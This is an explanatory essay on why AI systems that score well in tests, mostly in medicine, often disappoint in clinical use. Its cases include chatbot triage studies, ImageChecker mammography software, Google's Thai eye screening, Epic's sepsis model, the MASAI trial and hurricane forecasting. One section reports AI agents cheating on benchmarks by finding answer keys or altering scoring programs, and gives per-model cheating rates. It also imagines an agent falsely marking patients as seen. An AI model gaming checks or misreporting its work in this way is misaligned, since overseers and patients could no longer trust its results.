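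The calculation also assumes that the AI's sensitivity and specificity will be the same in the clinic as in the test, and they may not be. People in a screening programme tend to have earlier and milder disease, which is harder to spot.

Microsoft's next study may fill some of the gap. KSL reports that the researchers will test how well MAI-DxO triages patients in the emergency department waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where some patients will have nothing seriously wrong.

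### The people who have to use it

So far the AI has answered the questions on its own. The clearest evidence of what can happen when someone else has to use its answers is a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, decide what to do and name the conditions they suspected. Some were randomly assigned a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) to help them. A control group could use whatever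 they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

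The transcripts show how the advantage was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because people hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and people were hardly any better than chance at picking the right ones.

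The models' answers were sometimes at fault too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions in the style of the U.S. medical licensing exam, covering the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got that scenario right. They then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

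The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each for taking part. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a paragraph can tell them, and has much more reason to read the answer carefully. So the study may exaggerate how much gets lost. It could also understate the loss, because frightened people in pain may describe their symptoms worse than calm volunteers do.

A better model could plausibly fix part of this. It could ask about important symptoms, as doctors do, instead of waiting for patients to mention them, and it could end with one clear recommendation instead of a list. But a higher score on the licensing exam would be no evidence that it does either. Doctors who work with AI also fail to get its full benefit, for partly different reasons.

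### A good average with a bad emergency record

A system with a good average score can also be worst where mistakes matter most. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026). The study tested the chatbot on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for 960 answers in all. The variations changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

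In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or early respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two.

If one in 20 of a chatbot's users has an emergency, getting 52% of the emergencies wrong lowers its overall accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. A developer could offset that loss by making the chatbot slightly more accurate about colds.

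An average can also hide a weak stage within a single case. The Mass General Brigham study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 cases, and every model did badly at the open-ended start. Yet all of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. (HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* gives a looser figure, a failure rate below 40%.) A model that succeeded 90% of the time at four stages and 20% at the fifth would average 76%, which looks respectable.

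The 52% figure is open to a serious objection, however, because the chatbot had to choose one of four lettered levels of urgency, and patients don't talk to chatbots that way. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) reports a partial replication with five other models and 17 scenarios. In the most striking comparison, three of the models recommended emergency care at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, and every time when they could answer in their own words. Across all the scenarios, though, accuracy was only about six percentage points higher when the messages were written the way a patient would write them.

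This replication didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that the product is safe. It does show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would fail a real patient. The true figure could be much lower if the multiple-choice format caused most of the failures, or higher if real patients leave out as much information as the participants in Bean's study did. In either case, somebody would have to look at emergencies separately rather than rely on an average over all users.

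Better models can reduce this problem by missing fewer emergencies. But a better average score doesn't guarantee that a model misses fewer, and a hospital that sees only the average can't tell whether it does.

### Shortcuts, leaked answers and cheating

A system sometimes gets the right answer in a way that won't work anywhere else. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a well-known example. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, which alone is a very good clue to whether the patient has pneumonia.

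The score is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, the network scored 0.93. Ranking those patients only by hospital would have scored 0.86. On X-rays from a third system, where this clue was useless, the network's score fell to 0.82.

More capable models may be less prone to such shortcuts because they have learned from far more varied data. But a shortcut that works in every part of the test can't be detected from the score, however good the model is. Finding it requires testing the system at a hospital that had no part in its development.

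A score can also mislead if the test's questions and answers were in the model's training data, because it then partly measures memory. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand new problems to match a popular set of school maths questions (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, but the best models of the time did about equally well on both.

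Leakage doesn't seem to explain MAI-DxO's result either. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system. The journal had published most of them after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. A published case can still make a good test in this respect if it is new enough.

AI agents, which can run programs and open files on their own, have another option. Instead of solving the task, an agent can look for the answer key or alter the program that scores it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began to publish cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios:

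| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks on a benchmark, and nobody has checked how. If it cheated in 4.1% of its runs, it solved at least 76% of the tasks honestly. If it cheated in 50.9%, it may have solved as few as 29% honestly. The cheating rate would vary with the benchmark, because some tests give an agent many more opportunities to cheat than others. In the Boston study, o1 had no such opportunities because it could only read a file and write a list.

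The leading models in the table cheat much less than the worst ones, so this problem may shrink as developers work on it. But a more capable agent can also find cleverer ways to cheat and hide them better. Cheating makes the test score unreliable, and an agent that alters its score might also cheat in real use. If a hospital judged it by waiting times, for example, it might mark patients as seen when they hadn't been.

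### Tasks and whole jobs

Tests usually consist of tasks that somebody has already separated from a job and described clearly. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 both included OpenAI's GPT-5, and comparing them shows how much difference this can make.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5's work as good as the expert's or better 38.8% of the time. By December 2025 its successor, GPT-5.2, had reached 70.9%.

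The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested AI systems on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as architectural plans, animations and games. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the projects, and the best system on 2.5%.

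Both results are old by the standards of AI, and current models can finish much longer tasks than GPT-5 could, but the gap between the results is still informative. Part of it comes from the type of work, since the freelance projects involved a lot of video and 3D design, which models were bad at. Part of it probably also comes from the length of the projects. If a project has 20 steps, and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will finish only about 36% of projects without an error.

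That arithmetic also supports the optimists, because a small improvement at each step greatly increases the share of projects finished. At 99.5% per step, the same AI would finish 90% of the projects, and an AI that checks and corrects its work would finish even more. Better models may therefore remove this reason a score can mislead faster than any of the others.

A test can leave out part of a job. A triage nurse notices that a patient has gone pale, calms a frightened parent, and goes back to check on someone who has been waiting for two hours. A model that reads the nurse's notes could diagnose perfectly and still do none of this. A hospital can reasonably ignore these omissions if it wants the model to give the nurse a second opinion, but not if it wants the model to replace the nurse.

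### Tests that make a system look worse than it is

People who favour deployment can fairly complain that much of this evidence is out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in 2026, by which time much stronger models had replaced all three they tested. Much stronger models had also replaced o1 by the time the Boston results were published. Сизов reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement comes from the stronger models underneath it, so a medical system can improve just by switching to the next model.

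Artificial tests can also understate what a system can do. The multiple-choice format probably did this to some models in triage, and o3 may have marked down a few of MAI-DxO's correct answers. A test that bars an AI from searching the web or asking a follow-up question measures a less capable system than a hospital would get. Correcting a test therefore doesn't always lower the AI's score. The corrections to the MAI-DxO study went in both directions, letting the doctors use their textbooks again and giving the AI newer models.

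Developers could always reply to a study by saying that the model it tested is out of date, because new models come out faster than journals can publish. If that were always a good reply, no study could count against a product. Whether it is a good reply depends on what went wrong. If a model failed to recognise ketoacidosis, a newer model may well recognise it, so it's reasonable to ask for a retest before holding the old result against the newer model. But if the study had no healthy patients, or the doctors in it had no access to a specialist, a newer model doesn't correct those flaws in the study.

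Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether ordinary users would benefit or the gap would widen.

The quickest way to find out would be to repeat the study with a current model. The original cost about £2,900 in payments to participants, not counting the researchers' time. A company that sells medical advice to millions of people could afford to repeat it for every major release and let outsiders check the results. An objector could run it too, but the company might replace the product before the results came out. This is a good reason to make the developer responsible for the retest. It is much less clear that the developer should also have to run the comparison with specialists, or follow patients for a year, before anyone may use the system.

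## Systems that beat experts in tests and failed in use

Few AI systems have clearly beaten experts in a test and then clearly failed in ordinary use. Hardly anyone follows a product long enough to find out, and some of the best-known failures had never outscored an expert. The best example is software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). American radiologists were using it on most of the older women they screened years before anyone had settled whether it helped.

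### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system from R2 Technology. A radiologist read the mammogram as usual and then switched on ImageChecker, which marked suspicious spots on a screen. The radiologist looked at those spots again and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

According to the FDA (1998), the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88. The manufacturer ran the studies itself, on more than 40,000 mammograms. An advisory panel unanimously endorsed the device, according to *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. Favourable evidence soon came from an ordinary clinic, a breast centre in Plano, Texas, where a one-year study of 12,860 women found 20% more cancers with computer-aided detection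 and no harmful effect on recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that, in studies with an unusually high proportion of cancer cases, this kind of software consistently found a larger share of the cancers than radiologists did. It also put an average of one or two false marks on each case, so it beat radiologists at finding cancers but not at avoiding false alarms. The FDA approved it only as an aid to radiologists.

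In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection software for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. The following year Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased what it paid for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and puts the cost at over $400 million a year.

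### What happened in ordinary clinics

A large study of ordinary clinics didn't appear until 2007, nine years after the approval. Researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammogram records to cancer registries, used data from 1998 to 2002 on 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics installed ImageChecker during that time.

| At the seven clinics | Before ImageChecker | With ImageChecker |
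|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of all cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the differences in cancers found were not. Part of the rise in recalls could have been a return towards normal, because these seven clinics started with a lower recall rate than the other 36. But they ended up well above the others' rate of 112 women per 1,000.

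The study didn't refute the claim that radiologists would find 88% of cancers with the software, though. Only 156 of the mammograms they read with it came from women who turned out to have cancer, so the true detection rate could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%.

Lehman and colleagues had far more data, with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They cleared about the same share of healthy women either way (91.6% and 91.4%). This time the likely range for detection with the software was 84% to 87%, with no sign of the eight-point improvement the FDA had announced. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

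The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The software looked harmful in this group, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

Neither the women nor the clinics were randomly assigned to the software, so differences between the clinics could hide a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely to have been missed because the women in the two groups were similar in age, family history and breast density.

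### Why the advantage disappeared

The false marks were probably the main problem. The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider is that the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To benefit from it, a radiologist would have to act on that one mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who has just dismissed several hundred marks in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Retson and Eghtedari (2023), in *Expanding Horizons*, cite a study in which radiologists found up to 88% of the marks easy to dismiss.

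The software could also mislead radiologists by leaving a lesion unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. Radiologists may therefore have given too little weight to the marks and too much to their absence.

The early laboratory studies did not reveal either problem because they measured how many cancers the software marked on selected images. Some clinical studies had a different weakness, because the radiologist recorded one reading without the software and another immediately afterwards with it. The software then gets credit for anything found on the second look, and a radiologist who expects a second look may be less thorough the first time.

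### Who had to prove what

R2 Technology had the burden of proof before approval and met it. The standard was at fault, because the evidence that satisfied the FDA didn't predict what would happen in clinics. The case therefore counts against the view that putting the burden on the developer is enough.

After approval, nobody had to show that the software worked in ordinary use. Medicare raised its payment based on what Lehman and colleagues call sparse evidence, and publicly funded researchers took 17 years from the approval to establish that there was no benefit.

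By then the burden of proof had in effect moved to anyone who wanted to stop using the software. MedImaging reported in 2017 that use of it had kept growing despite the evidence. John Keen, a doctor at Cook County Hospital who led a review of the subject, warned that courts might treat the software as the standard of care. If they did, a radiologist who stopped using it and then missed a cancer could have struggled to defend that decision, even by citing Lehman's results.

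Kaiser Permanente's health plan in Washington state had refused to pay separately for computer-aided detection software, according to its payment policy, *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography*. In 2017 the standard billing description of a mammogram began to include the software, so the plan started paying for it as part of the mammogram.

Makers of such software now have to show the FDA that it improves radiologists' performance in the population it is meant for, according to the regulatory record in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. They can do so with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a set of test images. This rule might not have kept ImageChecker off the market, since the 1998 evidence was also about radiologists finding more cancers with its help.

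The history of ImageChecker shows how long a useless product can last once clinics have bought it. It is weak evidence about the quality of newer mammography AI, which is trained on far more images and has done much better in trials.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retina specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. Nurses typically sent photographs that looked normal to them in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist's answer took another week or two. Google's deep-learning system could give a result on the spot. On stored photographs, systems of this type had sensitivity and specificity above 90%.

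For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The main difficulty was that the system often gave no answer. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor photographs instead of guessing. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

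Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes thought the rejected picture showed a healthy eye and the trip was pointless. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

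The nurses saw advantages too. Several were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and hoped to use the system's results to support them. An accuracy test would not have measured this benefit or the wasted trips.

Newspapers and conference speakers often leave out the later results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both cleared about 95% of the patients who didn't have it. So the best evidence that the system outperforms specialists comes from its use in clinics, including the period when it frustrated the nurses.

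Both findings can be true, because the accuracy figures exclude what happens to patients after their photographs are rejected. Suppose 100 patients have sight-threatening disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 of them. It will catch about 73 of the other 80. If all 20 then go to the specialist and get the right diagnosis, the total is 93. If only half of them go, the total is 83, slightly fewer than the 85 that specialists would have caught from the photographs (assuming they could read the rejected ones as well as the rest). The more accurate system would then leave more people at risk of going blind, because some of them couldn't travel to another town to see the specialist.

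Google already had a European clearance that covered Thailand, so it could presumably have put the system into use with less scrutiny. Instead it ran a study in which specialists looked at every image, and its own researchers published the problems about 16 months after the first patient enrolled. Google carried the burden of proof in practice, and the problems came out while the system was still in a handful of clinics. The first version counts as a failure in use, but the way Google introduced it is a fairly good example for medical AI.

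### Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson

Two other systems come up in almost every discussion of failed medical AI, but neither is a good example of one that had beaten experts.

Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software made by Epic. Epic's sepsis model uses those records to calculate how likely a patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can start treatment early. Hundreds of hospitals used it. The figures in circulation measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it, but did not compare its performance with that of doctors or nurses.

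When Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021, it did much worse than earlier reports had suggested. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in their test the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients would get about 275 alerts. Staff would respond to about 242 false alarms while finding 33 of the patients, and would get no warning about the other 67.

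The model's overall score was 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Scores at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on another hospital's test could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

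The cause of the gap is harder to identify here than in the other cases, but the scoring method may be part of it. The model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and many evaluations judge it on each patient's highest prediction. An alert can therefore count as a success even if it came after doctors had started treatment.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a big improvement, but only a small share of its alerts were correct, and staff still had many to deal with. The paper recommends that every hospital test the model on its own patients. It also notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing so, which suggests that nobody carried the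 burden of proof for the first version. The hospitals relied on the vendor, and outside researchers checked the model only after it had spread.

IBM's Watson is even weaker evidence that test scores don't carry over to practice, because its health product never had a relevant score. Watson famously beat human experts on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which is no evidence that it could help treat cancer. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* describes IBM's health project as impractical and too inflexible to work at scale, despite millions of dollars of investment. IBM eventually sold the project off in parts.

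### Newer systems

Several reports from autumn 2026 describe similar problems. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective emergency department trial in which the AI was highly accurate, but exhausted doctors stopped using it as their shifts went on.

Suppose such a system would correct ten mistakes per 100 patients if doctors always consulted it. If they consult it for 80% of patients at the start of a shift and 20% at the end, it corrects eight mistakes per 100 patients at the start and two at the end. The benefit shrinks when doctors are tired and likely to be making more mistakes. A test in which every doctor sees the AI's answer for every case would not detect this decline.

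Another trial tested diagnostic software that was already certified. It saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Whether this is a failure depends on what the buyer wanted. A crowded clinic might be happy with software that lets its doctors see 12 patients in the time they used to see 10. But the developer would then need to prove that the clinic sees more patients, and a high diagnostic score is not evidence of that.

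A team from Tsinghua University and its affiliated hospital has used a system called AI-TEC in eye consultations in Beijing since November 2025. Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*, reports that misdiagnosis was not the system's biggest problem. Parker contrasts laboratory tests with hospital practice, where images are poor, consultations are rushed, and staff have to fit a new tool into their existing work. The Thai nurses had much the same difficulties six years earlier.

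### Which failures a short trial would have caught

In most of these cases, tests before use measured how well the machine handled images or records, and the problems came from what people did next. Radiologists dismissed marks, patients missed appointments, and doctors stopped clicking. Epic's first model is the exception because its predictions were much worse than expected.

An on-site trial would have caught some of these failures very quickly and others hardly at all. The table gives rough estimates. The mammography estimates assume that each clinic reads about 250 mammograms a month, as the seven ImageChecker clinics did.

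| Failure | What would reveal it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system rejects photographs | Counting rejections at one clinic | A few days |
| Epic's model misses sepsis | Running it on the hospital's past records | No new patients needed |
| Emergency doctors stop using the AI | Logging its use over whole shifts | A few weeks |
| ImageChecker increases recalls | 2,000 mammograms with it and 2,000 without | Two to three months at seven clinics |
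| ImageChecker doesn't help to find more cancers | About 750,000 mammograms, by the 2007 researchers' estimate | About 35 years at seven clinics |

The extra recalls were a warning sign that would have been easy to detect in 1998. But they wouldn't have settled the matter, because extra recalls can be worth it if they find more cancers. Breast cancer is so uncommon among women who attend screening that no short trial could have shown whether the extra recalls were finding more cancers.

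A rule requiring 750,000 mammograms before any use would therefore have kept out even a device that worked. A better time to ask for the evidence was probably 2002, when Medicare could have paid the higher rate only to clinics that reported their recalls and cancers, along with a comparison group that didn't use the software. About 250 clinics of that size would have produced 750,000 mammograms in a year, so Medicare would have had its answer long before 2015.

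The Thai study shows that banning a system over early failures could also harm patients. If the health ministry had banned this one because of the rejected photographs, patients would have lost a tool that later missed about nine in 100 cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 15 for specialists. The failures were good reasons to fix the lighting, the internet connections and the referral rule.

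### How much weight the cases can bear

We can't tell from these cases how often AI systems fail. A hospital that drops a disappointing tool has little reason to write about it, and the company that sold the tool has even less. But a tool that works doesn't make the news either, while a spectacular failure gets retold for years. It's hard to tell whether the reported cases overstate or understate how often these systems fail.

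Most of the systems are also old. Retson and Eghtedari note that ImageChecker's developers trained it on only several hundred cases, and that it took about six minutes to analyse a mammogram. Google's system and Epic's first model also predate current AI. A current model could probably read some of the photographs that Google's system rejected, and it should raise far fewer false alarms than ImageChecker.

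A stronger model helps less with a slow internet connection or a patient who can't take another day off work. It may not help tired doctors much either, since those in the 2026 trial gave up on a system that was already accurate.

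## Systems that held up in trials and in service

Newer mammography AI has a much better record than the software American clinics bought in the 2000s. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with the country's normal practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

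Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The table also includes detection rates from Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

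| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but finding more cancers that would never have caused harm would also raise that share. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would presumably have found many of the other 65 cancers, so those women were diagnosed a year or two earlier. But some of the 65 might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

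In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel doubts that there was much overdiagnosis. It points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

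### Proving that a system is not much worse

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers choose a margin in advance and try to show that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than that. They don't try to prove that it's better. This design suits a system whose main attraction is that it saves work. Radiologists are in short supply, so if women are no worse off with the AI, 44% fewer readings is a good enough reason to use it.

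The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, and after allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI passed because 18% is below the 20% margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Which side wins on these figures depends on what each has to prove. Supporters of the AI could not have proved that it reduces interval cancers, because a 12% difference could easily be due to chance, and opponents could not have proved that it increases them. The supporters won because they only had to prove that any increase was below a fifth.

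In a trial like this, the AI's supporters still bear the burden of proof, because the AI fails if there is too little evidence. If MASAI had found the same rates in a tenth as many women, it couldn't have ruled out a doubling of interval cancers, so the AI would have failed. But a trial with a good chance of proving a 12% reduction would have needed about 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

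Choosing the margin is a value judgement. In a programme that screens a million women a year, a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers, and somebody has to decide whether the saved work justifies that risk. Permitted increases can also compound. If a programme replaced its system four times, and each new system had 18% more interval cancers than the last, the rate would almost double even though every system had passed. Comparing each new system with the original two radiologists would prevent this.

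### What the wait cost

The final result came out four years and nine months after the first woman enrolled. Enrolment took 20 months, and the researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. Analysis and publication took about 13 more months. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues had already reported the higher detection rate in March 2025, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

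Suppose a programme that screens a million women a year could have installed the AI in April 2021 and would have got the same results as the trial. By waiting until January 2026, it missed the chance to find about 6,650 cancers at an earlier screening. It also had about 1,000 more interval cancers, although the trial's margin of error runs from 2,900 more to 1,500 fewer. Its radiologists did about 880,000 readings a year that the AI would have made unnecessary.

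The trial didn't measure deaths, so any figure for them is a guess. If finding the cancer earlier would have saved one in 20 of those 6,650 women, the wait led to about 330 deaths. The number would be far lower if many of the cancers were harmless.

This loss is apparent only in hindsight. In 2021 nobody knew that the AI would do well, and the last software meant to find more breast cancers had led to more recalls and no clear benefit. A programme that paid for the AI then would have risked the same result.

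Waiting during the ten months after March 2025 is harder to defend. By then a randomized trial had shown that the AI found more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms, and the main open question was whether interval cancers would rise. By waiting for the answer, our imaginary programme found about 1,170 fewer cancers at screening. It could instead have started using the AI while two radiologists kept reading every mammogram. The programme would have saved no work during those months, but it would probably have kept much of the extra detection and could easily have switched the AI off.

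The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and there is now a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on stored mammograms from Norway. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the new version gave its top score to 93.5% and the old one to 87.1%. For interval cancers there was no real difference (44.5% and 45.0%). For an update like this, a comparison on stored images seems enough without another five-year trial, provided the programme keeps counting interval cancers.

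### The hurricane model

The U.S. National Hurricane Center needed much less time to test an AI that outperformed the center's own experts. NOAA, its parent agency, describes an agreement under which Google supplies storm forecasts in near real time, the government evaluates each new model, and both sides share the results publicly.

Google DeepMind's model learned from decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in a test on past storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The center began using AI models in its operations alongside its traditional ones in late June 2025.

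The center's forecasters publish a forecast every six hours while a storm is active. After the season, the center compares each forecast position with the storm's actual path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) give the results for 2025 in *Forecast Verification Report*. The table shows the average errors of the forecasters and the model, in nautical miles, on the same set of forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
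|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues call the model's lead in the Atlantic slight, which seems too modest for an 18% smaller error at three days. Still, its lead over the official forecast was less than a day, since its three-day forecast was about as accurate as the official forecast for 63 hours ahead in the Atlantic and 57 hours in the Pacific. Google's "extra day" is measured against other models, while official forecasters combine the best of those models with their own judgement. They could also see DeepMind's output, so their errors would probably have been larger without it.

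The forecasters predicted intensity, the strength of a storm's winds, about as well as the model in the Atlantic and better than it at every range in the eastern Pacific.

To check that nobody looks good just because the storms were easy, the center also compares every forecast with a simple statistical model that knows nothing about the current weather:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

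For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline error was 293.5 nautical miles. Measured against that baseline, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%.

DeepMind's track forecasts did even better in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that through 6 September they beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The model's intensity forecasts were again about as accurate as the official ones. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of the year came only in October. Conventional models at first predicted that this hurricane, Isaias, would head for Louisiana, as Meszaros (2026) describes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, but its forecasts of the storm's strength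 were worse than the official ones.

A good record doesn't carry over to other AI models, or even to other tasks. According to Lowry, the European weather centre's AI was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting where storms would go in 2025, but worse than a simple climatology at predicting their strength. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

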